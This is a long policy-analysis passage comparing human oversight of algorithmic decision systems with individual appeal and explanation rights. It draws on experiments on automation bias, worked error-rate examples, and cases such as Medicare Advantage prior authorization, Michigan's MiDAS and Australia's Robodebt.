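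These studies asked people which decision-maker they would choose in advance, not what they would want after a refusal. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, came closer to that second question. They showed 267 people a fictional loan process and varied whether it included explanations, a human who could correct the algorithm's mistakes, and a right to contest the decision. The loan was for a holiday in some cases and a home in others.

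In Yurrita and colleagues' study of loan decisions, explanations made people think they had received fairer information, and the right to contest made them think the procedure was fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either perception, and their further analysis suggested that oversight might even make a process seem less consistent and more biased. The stakes of the loan made no detectable difference.

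This result is limited evidence. With 267 participants and several features varying at once, the study could have missed a small effect of oversight, and nobody in it had really lost a loan. Participants sometimes gave their voice and influence low ratings even when they could appeal. In an earlier experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Yurrita and colleagues cite, none of the appeal designs improved perceptions of fairness.

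Of Kaminski's three versions of the dignitary argument, the evidence most weakens the claim that any machine decision treats people as objects, since many people choose the machine when they can. A Kantian could reply that dignity does not depend on public opinion, and that choosing an algorithm is different from having a bank impose one. That reply is fair, but it makes the claim much harder to use to justify legislation that the public is supposed to want.

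The other two versions of the dignitary argument are stronger because they concern being treated as an individual and knowing how one has been judged. Rights to contest a decision and to have it explained serve those interests whether or not a human made the original decision. The loan experiment suggests that people value such rights, so the argument seems to support a right to challenge a decision more strongly than a right to have a human make it.

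### Where the two regimes get in each other's way

Kaminski concedes that the two regimes will sometimes be in tension. An individual right could become an excuse for neglecting the system, much as online consent came to protect companies. Mayer-Schönberger explains that companies embraced consent because it moved responsibility onto individuals. A bank could treat appeals the same way, leaving a fault in its model because reviewers correct its errors for the few applicants who complain.

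Oversight and individual review can also conflict over consistency. An overseer wants the bank to treat similar applicants alike, while a reviewer may depart from the usual result because of an applicant's circumstances. Participants in the loan experiment wanted a standard process based on facts, but they also wanted it to take account of personal situations. If the bank records why each reviewer made an exception, its overseers can check whether other applicants deserved the same one. Without those records, applicants may get exceptions just because they argue well.

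Explanations can also conflict with accuracy. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* raises the question of whether courts should use more interpretable systems even if they are less accurate, and lenders may face the same choice. Explaining a complex model's decisions afterwards may not avoid that choice, because Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* questions whether there is reliable evidence that explanations of AI outputs are suitable for this purpose. Suppose a bank's complex model gets 98% of 100,000 applications right and a simple one gets 96%. The simple model would give every applicant reasons she could understand and dispute, but it would make 2,000 more mistakes. Kaminski's three purposes can be used to identify what the bank would gain and lose, but not to decide how a legislature should weigh one against another.

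## The case for trusting neither until it is shown to work: evidence on human reviewers

Kaminski's case for requiring both safeguards assumes that people can operate them competently. A bank's overseers must notice if its software marks down the self-employed, and its reviewers must recognise a wrongful refusal. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts that people can reliably correct an algorithm's decisions. On this view, a law shouldn't rely on human oversight until somebody has shown that it works.

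In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents. Twenty of them restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen require that officials keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm, and seven, including the draft AI Act, call for "meaningful" human input. Almost all of them depend on people to catch the algorithm's mistakes, but Green found that they rarely cite evidence that people can.

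Green collected discouraging evidence about human reviewers. London police officers judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from risk scores, but typically to detain people who would have been released based on their scores, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The usual remedies did not help much. Explanations could make people trust wrong advice more, and training reduced automation bias without removing it. Green thinks part of the problem is inherent, because organisations install an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

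Some of this evidence comes from Green's earlier experiments with Yiling Chen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one from 2019, in which participants made decisions about defendants awaiting trial after reading their files, with or without a risk score. According to Green, such advice can make people more accurate overall, but they usually override it in the wrong cases.

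Green's other objection is that a nominal human check can make a bad system look acceptable. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green makes a similar point about Eric Loomis, whose sentence the Wisconsin court upheld partly because the judge would have imposed it without the risk score. There is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the judge's freedom to ignore it is a weak safeguard.

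### Green's alternative

Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in a written report before using it. The agency would first have to explain why the algorithm should have any role. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. For other uses, whether the agency could use the algorithm would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests support the algorithm.

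| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also test how well they perform together. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, then with the officials who would use the system, followed by monitoring once it is in use. The agency would publish its report and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the council approves it.

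Under a rule like Article 14 of the AI Act, a housing agency that wanted software to rank families for subsidised flats could appoint a trained overseer and start using it. Green's proposal would require the agency to first give caseworkers files with known mistakes in the rankings and count how many the caseworkers caught. The agency would also have to show that caseworkers made better decisions with the software than without it.

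This is itself a system-level duty, but unlike the oversight duty in the AI Act, it treats the human as another component that might fail. Its main weakness is that the existing human process does not have to pass the same test. Green answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its process in other ways, but the proposal does not require it to.

### Experiments on hiring and lending

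In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Most of the researchers work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. These people added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for doing a job, and decided how much of a profitable investment to return to a lender, which stood in for repaying a loan. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

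One group of professionals decided alone. A second saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make the professionals more cautious, and they were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without any AI, they had favoured women over men. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model replaced it with a preference for men and also led them to discriminate against Italians. The fair model did not reduce bias based on nationality.

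But the professionals often went against the software. Even when it graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following it. They ignored much of the useful advice, yet the bias still affected their choices. An auditor who looked only at how often they disagreed with the software might have thought they were exercising independent judgement.

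Earlier research, including work by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on public-sector decisions, suggested that people follow AI selectively, when it supports what they already believe. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices, but no more strongly with AI than without it. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the software.

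Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found a larger effect on résumé screening. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. The researchers made the candidates about equally qualified, signalled their race through names and memberships, and simulated the AI's recommendations to control its bias. Across 1,526 rounds, the 528 participants chose White and non-White candidates equally often when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured a group, they chose its members up to 90% of the time. Previous hiring experience made no difference.

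Because the candidates were similar, participants had little reason to prefer any of them and lost nothing by following the AI. They might have resisted a recommendation to interview someone obviously worse. But many real shortlists contain nearly equal candidates, and a biased tool could do most of its harm in choosing between them.

Other professions have similar problems. The EDPS report of 2025 describes a study of 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, however experienced they were. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked an AI's labels. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Organisations that make staff justify every override in writing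 add this kind of effort. The rule may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the software easier than correcting it.

### Where people improved on the software

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence as mixed and points to cases in which operators did catch a system's errors. Two newer studies of people at work also found more favorable results than the experiments did.

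In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 searches for job candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The software recommends 100 people for each job, and recruiters can either check the list or skip it and search for themselves. The study compared the selection rates of women and men as a ratio, where 1 means equal rates and a lower figure means women were selected at a lower rate than men.

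| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the software's list, with no human involved | 0.699 |
| People whom recruiters contacted from the list | 0.791 |
| People whom recruiters found after skipping the list | 0.813 |
| People whom recruiters found by searching after they had checked the list | 0.876 |

Recruiters therefore reduced the software's bias, even though the search results hid each candidate's name, photograph and gender. They also had far more freedom than Wilson's participants. On average they viewed about 106 CVs per job, and they could look for people the software had not recommended. The comparison between checking and skipping the list is less reliable, because recruiters chose which jobs to check it for, and those jobs may have differed from the rest. The study measures equality between men and women, so it doesn't show whether the recruiters found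 better candidates.

The most encouraging result comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in the United States. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child being taken into foster care. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams did not investigate more families overall.

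The teams did not just investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that having a family's history summarised in the score left them freer to think about what had changed. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases.

The trial shows that the algorithm helped the social workers. It is less clear whether the social workers improved on the algorithm, because there was no group of families for which the algorithm decided alone. The researchers say such a group would have been legally and practically impossible. They instead estimated how the algorithm would have performed alone, and concluded that social workers who had its score probably did better.

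The trial also shows a problem with Green's proposal. No laboratory test could have measured hospital admissions two years later or shown how teams behaved with real families, so an agency that had to prove the benefit before any real use could never have run the trial. The proposal would work better if it counted a limited randomised trial as part of the proof.

Sterz and colleagues describe four conditions that may help explain why some reviewers do better than others. An overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and an intention to prevent harm. The child protection teams could ignore the score and knew about the latest allegation, which the score did not include. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had just as much power, but they saw only the facts the software had already used.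 A bank employee who can override a score but has no other information is in much the same position.

### Reviewing a stronger model

Huq warns that reviewers can create more errors than they correct. This warning matters more as software improves, because reviewers have fewer mistakes to correct and more correct decisions that they could wrongly reverse. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 decisions, catch half of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverse 2% of the right ones.

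| Software's accuracy | Errors before review | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 500 | 180 | 680 |
| 98% | 200 | 100 | 196 | 296 |

The same reviewers cut errors by about a third with the weaker software but raise them by almost half with the stronger software. To avoid a net increase in errors with the stronger software, they could reverse only about 1% of its correct decisions.

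Reviewers may also become less careful as the software gets better. Kaya and Bogers cite a recruiting study by Dell'Acqua, who calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters in the study benefited from lower-quality AI, but when they had higher-quality AI, they did worse than inexperienced ones.

It's hard to say how far this applies to the best models of late 2026, because the tools in these studies were much simpler. The Joint Research Centre used random forests, a standard method for small datasets, and the child protection score came from a type of regression. I suspect that checking every decision will become less useful as models improve, except where the reviewer has information that the model lacks. Even that advantage could shrink, since a model with access to the notes from the child protection hotline would have the latest allegation too.

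One alternative is to send people only the cases in which the software is unsure. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the software produces a set of possible answers that has a guaranteed minimum chance of including the right one. If the set contains one answer, the software decides. If it contains several, a person chooses from them. This has improved accuracy on some tasks. But an applicant whom the software confidently misjudges would never reach a person this way, and would still need a way to ask for one.

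### Overseers of systems and reviewers of single cases

Nearly all of this evidence is about people who review one case at a time, before the decision is final. Green defines "human oversight" similarly, as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. The findings therefore apply most directly to reviewers such as a bank employee who approves each refusal before it goes out.

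The experiments above apply less directly to an employee who reopens a refusal because the applicant has contested it. Green expects little from such reviews, since people are poor at deciding when to override an algorithm. But none of those experiments gave the reviewer a complaint or new evidence to consider, so records of real appeals are a better test.

The overseer of a whole system instead looks for patterns across many decisions. Suppose a software update cuts the approval rate for self-employed applicants from 60% to 40%. An overseer can notice this by counting, without being any better than the software at predicting who will repay. Automation bias should matter less here because the overseer isn't deciding whether to accept a particular score.

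System overseers can fail for other reasons, though. The EDPS report gives the example of Ofqual, England's exams regulator, whose 2020 algorithm for standardising grades gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm. Other overseers have a conflict of interest, like the quality reviewers at the Board of Veterans' Appeals.

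The Joint Research Centre's experiment gives some indirect support to system-level control, since removing gender from the model reduced bias where a warning to reviewers had not. But the researchers already knew which variables to remove, and they didn't test whether an overseer would have found the bias. The professionals' own bias over nationality also remained after the change. The Centre calls for a shift from individual oversight to an integrated system that deals with both human and AI bias in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). That seems sensible, but experiments on system overseers appear to be scarce, and poor results for case reviewers don't show that overseers would do better.

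### When two checks miss the same errors

If neither safeguard is reliable, a legislature could still benefit from having both, to the extent that the second catches cases the first misses.

Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and the bank's overseers and case reviewers would each miss 30% of these errors. If the two checks are independent, the overseers miss 300 errors and the reviewers miss 90 of those, or 9% of the total.

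Now suppose that the reviewers miss 80% of the errors that the overseers missed. Both groups then miss 240 errors, or 24% of the total. The reviewers are no worse overall, since they still miss 300 errors, but they now catch only 60 of the errors that the overseers missed, compared with 210 when the checks were independent.

By the definition at the start, the two safeguards are substitutes in both cases. Each catches 700 errors alone, and together they catch 910 if they are independent and 760 in the other case, both well below the sum of 1,400. But dropping the reviewers would let through 210 more errors in the independent case, compared with 60 in the other, so a legislature needs to know how much the safeguards overlap as well as how good each one is.

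Two checks are likely to miss the same errors if both rely on the same score or the same faulty income record. The AI Act requires two people to verify a biometric match separately, but they could miss the same errors if both see the software's answer before they look at the faces. An overseer who studies patterns and a reviewer who reads documents should be more independent than two reviewers looking at the same screen. Organisations can also ask reviewers for a preliminary decision before showing them the software's answer, which Green says can improve results.

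### What regulators expect of reviewers

Recent guidance on what counts as human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR goes further than the older guidelines, but most of it is advice.

In its 2025 report, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions use personal data, calls oversight "meaningful" if it improves the quality of decisions and "effective" if it has a tangible positive impact, such as preventing harm. These definitions depend on results, so a trained reviewer with plenty of time and authority would fail the test if the decisions were no better. The EDPS also says that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume the process is automated. The report does not claim to interpret the law.

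In May 2026 the EDPS followed it with a list of practical measures, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. EU institutions can use it to assess themselves, but it is not a test of legal compliance. For systems that make or recommend decisions about people, it recommends:

- having more than one person independently check decisions with serious effects
- testing staff from time to time without the software's help
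- giving the people affected an accessible way to appeal, and using their feedback to improve the system

In a separate part, the EDPS says that operators who supervise a system and can intervene in it should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, and should have a maximum workload for each shift. It also suggests planting errors to see whether operators notice them, and auditing a sample of both favourable and unfavourable decisions.

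The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) focused on individual decisions in *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a consultation draft from March 2025. The draft mainly covers the human involvement that keeps a decision from being solely automated, though the AP says much of it also applies to reviews on request. The AP says reviewers should be able to consider facts that the algorithm doesn't have. In one example, software flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment. If reviewers can't take such facts into account, the decision may still count as solely automated. The AP also warns about pressure from employers, such as an insurance intermediary that tells its reviewers not to side with policyholders too often.

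Regulatory guidance conflicts on how often reviewers should disagree with the software. Green notes that some official guidance treats constant agreement as a sign that a decision is in effect automated, but the EDPS says that a system that needs frequent human intervention is badly designed and should not be in use. Both concerns are reasonable, but they make the override rate hard to interpret. A reviewer who reverses 2% of decisions could be catching every mistake made by software that is 98% accurate, or reversing good decisions at random. Agreement between two reviewers is just as ambiguous, since two people who always copy the software will always agree.

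### Testing whether oversight works

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check whether an organisation complies with Article 14 of the AI Act. An auditor can use a checklist, confirming for example that the overseer has had training and that the system has a stop button. This is cheap, but an organisation could pass even if its overseers never catch a bad output. The auditor can instead watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. This is much more informative, but it takes expertise and money, and the results may not apply in another workplace or after a software update.

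Article 14 doesn't expressly require either. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, argued for making such tests compulsory. Walter (2023) would use human overseers only where they have been proven to prevent harm in the case at hand. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in clinical trials, also treats human review as a control that needs its own evaluation.

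Planting errors would make reviewers easier to test. If a bank's software is wrong 2% of the time, reviewers would have to check about 2,500 real decisions to see 50 mistakes, and someone would need to know which decisions were wrong. The bank could instead mix 50 invented wrongful refusals into the queue. If reviewers caught 35 of them, the estimated detection rate would be 70%, with a margin of error from roughly 56% to 81%. The bank should also plant correct refusals, because otherwise a reviewer who reversed everything would get a perfect score. Planted errors might be easier to spot than real ones, so the result is probably an upper limit.

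These tests need an agreed right answer, which is easy enough to establish when the software has misread a payslip but much harder when the question is whether a hiring decision was fair. Langer and colleagues point out that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the provider may have built the system around one statistical measure, while the overseer has to apply EU discrimination law, which depends more on context and judges' intuition. If an overseer accepts a ranking that meets the provider's measure, it may be impossible to tell whether automation bias influenced them or they took a defensible view of what the law requires.

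## Which errors each regime finds: audits, appeals and what happened in practice

Even competent overseers and reviewers would tend to find different mistakes. If a bank's scoring software marks down the self-employed, an overseer can see it in the approval rates. Suppose the software also rejects a teacher's application because her file contains a stranger's unpaid debt. An audit would probably miss that, since one wrong entry hardly changes any average, but the teacher would recognise the mistake as soon as she saw her file.

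The value of having both safeguards depends partly on how many mistakes share a cause and partly on whether the people who look for shared faults learn from complaints.

### An audit and an appeals process at one bank

Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. One faulty rule caused 700 of the wrong refusals, and separate errors in people's data caused the other 300. If one in ten people in each group appeals and 80% of those appeals succeed, appeals correct 56 of the refusals caused by the rule and 24 of those caused by data errors. An audit that finds the rule and leads the bank to reopen every affected case corrects all 700.

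| | Corrected errors from the faulty rule | Corrected data errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals alone | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Audit alone, if it finds the rule | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Both, if the audit finds the rule | 700 | 24 | 724 |
| Both, if the audit misses the rule | 56 | 24 | 80 |

Having both corrects 724 refusals and not 780, because the audit would have helped 56 of the successful appellants anyway.

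The audit might miss the rule, though. Let p be the probability that auditors find it on their own, and q the probability that they find it when they can also see the results of appeals. With both safeguards in place, the bank corrects 80 refusals whatever happens, and 644 more if the auditors find the rule. On average, the bank corrects:

- 80 + 644q refusals with both safeguards together
- 80 + 700p refusals if we add up what each safeguard achieves alone

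The safeguards are complements if the first figure is larger, which requires q to be more than about 1.09 times p.

| p | q | Both together | Sum of each alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 273 | 290 | Substitutes |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 466 | 290 | Complements |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 724 | 745 | Substitutes |

In the first row, the auditors learn nothing from appeals, so the safeguards only overlap. In the second, appeals double the auditors' chance of finding the rule, and the two safeguards together achieve far more than they would separately. In the third, the auditors are so good that appeals can hardly help them. If p is above 0.92, the safeguards cannot be complements, because q cannot be higher than 1.

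Even if the auditors were certain to find the rule, appeals would still correct 24 data errors that nobody else was looking for.

Appeals can also help auditors even when they correct almost none of the errors. If only one in a hundred of the wrongly refused people appealed, about eight would win, less than 1% of the people the bank had wronged. But the same rule would have caused five or six of those eight refusals, and an auditor who read the files might well notice.

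### What the example assumes

The example treats every wrong refusal as equally bad and leaves out wrong approvals. It also assumes reviewers never reverse a correct refusal, which Huq would dispute. These simplifications make appeals look a little better than they are.

In the example, people also have the same chance of winning an appeal whatever caused their refusal. In practice, someone with a stranger's debt on her file can prove the mistake, but a reviewer may apply the bank's own policy to a self-employed applicant and uphold the refusal. If reviewers always did that, appeals would correct only the 24 data errors. The auditors would also see no successful appeals about the rule, so they would have to look for patterns among the people whose appeals failed.

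The most important assumption is that the bank reopens past cases. If it only changes the rule for future applicants, the audit protects them but corrects none of the 1,000 refusals, and an appeal is the only remedy for people already refused.

### Appeals against health insurers and online platforms

Appeal records suggest that one in ten is a realistic figure. Some of the best records come from Medicare Advantage, the part run by private insurers of the US health programme for older and disabled people. These insurers often require prior authorization, meaning that a doctor must get their approval before providing a treatment. They increasingly use AI to review these requests, but clinical staff review them too, so the figures combine human and automated decisions.

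Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024 and fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a US health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019. The insurers reversed 80.7% of the refusals they reconsidered, which is roughly 380,000, or 9% of all refusals. About 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged.

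KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives the newest figures, which look different. In 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that were appealed. The difference from 2024 may not reflect a real change, because the new figures leave out smaller insurers and the reversal rate leaves out urgent requests. The figures also don't show how many people appealed, because insurers only have to publish percentages.

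The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms a similar right to challenge decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. Over about two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate seems to have risen. Maynard, in *DSA appeals*, added up the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and found that they had fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints they resolved. That total excludes Google Search, which received 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose the outcomes.

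These are very many corrections, and an audit that fixed a rule for the future would not have restored the deleted posts. But in the first half of 2025, the platforms made 99% of their decisions to enforce their own terms and conditions. A reviewer who works for the platform can find that a post did not break a rule, but is unlikely to find the rule unfair. Users can take a dispute to an independent body, but these bodies reviewed only about 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the same six months. They overturned 52% of the decisions in the cases they closed.

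### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The Medicare Advantage figures are compatible with almost any error rate, so they don't show that insurers get four out of five refusals wrong. Even if every reversal in 2024 corrected a mistake and every refusal the insurers upheld was right, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 9%, if all the unchallenged refusals were right, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

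Checking a random sample of decisions is a much better way to find out how many are wrong than counting successful appeals. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, reviewed a sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. It estimated that 13% of refusals were for treatment that met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2014–16, by contrast, insurers overturned about 75% of the refusals that people appealed. The difference in years can hardly explain such a large gap.

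Figures from the same report give a rough estimate of the share of mistakes that appeals correct. Insurers refused 1.5 million requests in 2018 and overturned 86,193 of those refusals on appeal. If 13% of that year's refusals were wrong, there were about 195,000 mistakes, and appeals corrected at most 44% of them. Using the 75% reversal rate as the error rate for all refusals would have given an estimate of more than 1.1 million mistakes.

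People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, especially when a doctor who knows the coverage rules can tell them the insurer is wrong. But whether people appeal also depends on their ability to do so, as Huq argued about wealthy families and exam grades. In 2024, the share of refusals appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. Differences in the two companies' patients, doctors and procedures seem a more likely explanation than CVS's refusals being twelve times as bad.

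A reversal also does not prove the first decision was a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. An overseer who learned this would need to improve the request form, not the software or the medical criteria.

Reversal rates also depend on what happens after an appeal fails. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Two other kinds of US health plan lack this step, and their insurers reversed only 47% and 43% of refusals on appeal in 2025. KFF reports that the Inspector General suggested Medicare Advantage insurers review first appeals more carefully because they expect an outside check. If so, a low reversal rate can result from careless review of appeals as well as from careful first decisions.

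### What auditors can learn from appeals

Auditors can still use appeals without knowing the true error rate, because a large difference in reversal rates between similar groups of cases shows them where to look. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12% of these requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals and won 95% of those appeals. The Office's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that the same insurers reversed only 36% of appealed refusals for long-term hospital care.

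One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the nursing facility requests. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers decided themselves, and insurers overturned 97% of its refusals on appeal. The Inspector General concluded that some patients had not received necessary care at first, and worried about the refusals that nobody had challenged. It asked CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, to address whatever was going wrong in the initial reviews.

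Here, appeals gave auditors a reason to look at one service and one contractor, which is the effect q represents in the bank example. They did not identify the fault, which usually takes a closer look at the files. The 2022 study examined the files in its sample and found that some insurers used clinical criteria that are not in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. One change could fix that shared fault for every patient. The study also found claims that insurers had refused to pay because a staff member had overlooked a document, which no change to the criteria would prevent.

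But CMS has been slow to use this information. The Inspector General advised it in 2018 to improve its oversight of appeals data, and CMS had not done so by March 2022. It normally collects totals for each insurance contract, without separating scans from nursing care, so a fault in one service can go unnoticed. CMS began a pilot in 2026 to collect more detail. It neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations on nursing facilities.

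### MiDAS: a review of people who had not appealed

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a $47 million computer system called MiDAS, which flagged claims as fraudulent. Fraud findings suddenly rose. Michigan imposes large penalties for unemployment fraud, and Huq writes in Psyche that the agency's revenue grew from $3 million to $69 million.

By December 2016 the agency had reviewed its own findings in 22,427 cases and overturned 93% of them, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016).

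*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reported the full results for findings from October 2013 to August 2015.

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

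The official review therefore confirms the 85% figure that Huq and others cite, but a reversed fraud finding did not always mean that the agency had paid the person correctly. In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In other cases, an employer had reported a quarter's wages and the agency later discovered that the person had not earned them in the weeks they claimed benefits.

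Comparing the two rows is also not a fair test of what investigators add, because the agency did not refer cases at random, and the referred cases may have been stronger or weaker from the start. Even with an investigator, almost half of the findings were wrong, which is consistent with the discouraging results of experiments on reviewers.

MiDAS is especially useful for comparing audits with appeals because nobody in the table had appealed. Appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the same period, about 7% of the total. The review reversed roughly 44,000 fraud findings, or 70% of those it examined. Judges reversed or changed 41% of all the agency's decisions that reached them in the year to September 2016. Not all of those decisions were about fraud, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but they give reason not to assume that people who don't appeal have weaker cases.

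The review also differed from an ordinary audit because the agency went through past cases without waiting for anyone to ask, as the bank does in the invented example. If the agency had only repaired MiDAS, those 44,000 findings would have stood.

Neither routine auditing nor appeals seem to have been enough to start the review. Reporters at FOX 17, a local television station, had investigated the false accusations for more than two years, and the agency later thanked Congressman Sander Levin and the state legislature for drawing attention to the problem. Michigan also stopped issuing fraud findings by computer alone, according to FOX 17's *Michigan reviews, overturns more unemployment fraud cases* (2017). Huq writes that the state decommissioned MiDAS in 2015, but a consultant was still reviewing the system in August 2017.

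The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Many people got nothing back because they had not yet paid the penalty. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) reported that refunds were due in 13% of reversed cases.

The lawsuits dealt with matters that the review did not. In one, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed to keep delaying collection while a person's appeal was pending, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). In another, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), claimants said the state had seized their money without fair notice or a chance to respond. The Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages under the state constitution, and the state agreed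 to a $20 million settlement later that year. An agency can withdraw a false accusation on its own, but these claimants needed an individual right to seek compensation.

### Robodebt: hundreds of successful appeals and no correction

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme, begun in 2015, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the fortnights of the year or the period of employment, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit they had received, and they could not explain the difference, the department demanded repayment.

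Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. The software would infer that she earned A$500 in every fortnight she was on benefits, although she had truthfully reported earning nothing. To disprove this, she might have to find payslips from five years earlier.

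The fault was built into the method, so it affected anyone whose income varied. A pilot had already suggested that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

Appeals repeatedly exposed the fault. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. Carney reached the same conclusion four more times that year. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate, because it relied on averaging, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. In another 114 cases the tribunal accepted averaging, but the Commissioner found that those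 decisions had not considered the relevant law.

The department treated these rulings as decisions about individual debts and went on averaging. It did not appeal against Carney's rulings, which helped keep them secret. The tribunal's first tier heard cases in private and did not publish its decisions, whereas an appeal to the second tier would have made the rulings public. People with identical debts therefore could not learn that others had won.

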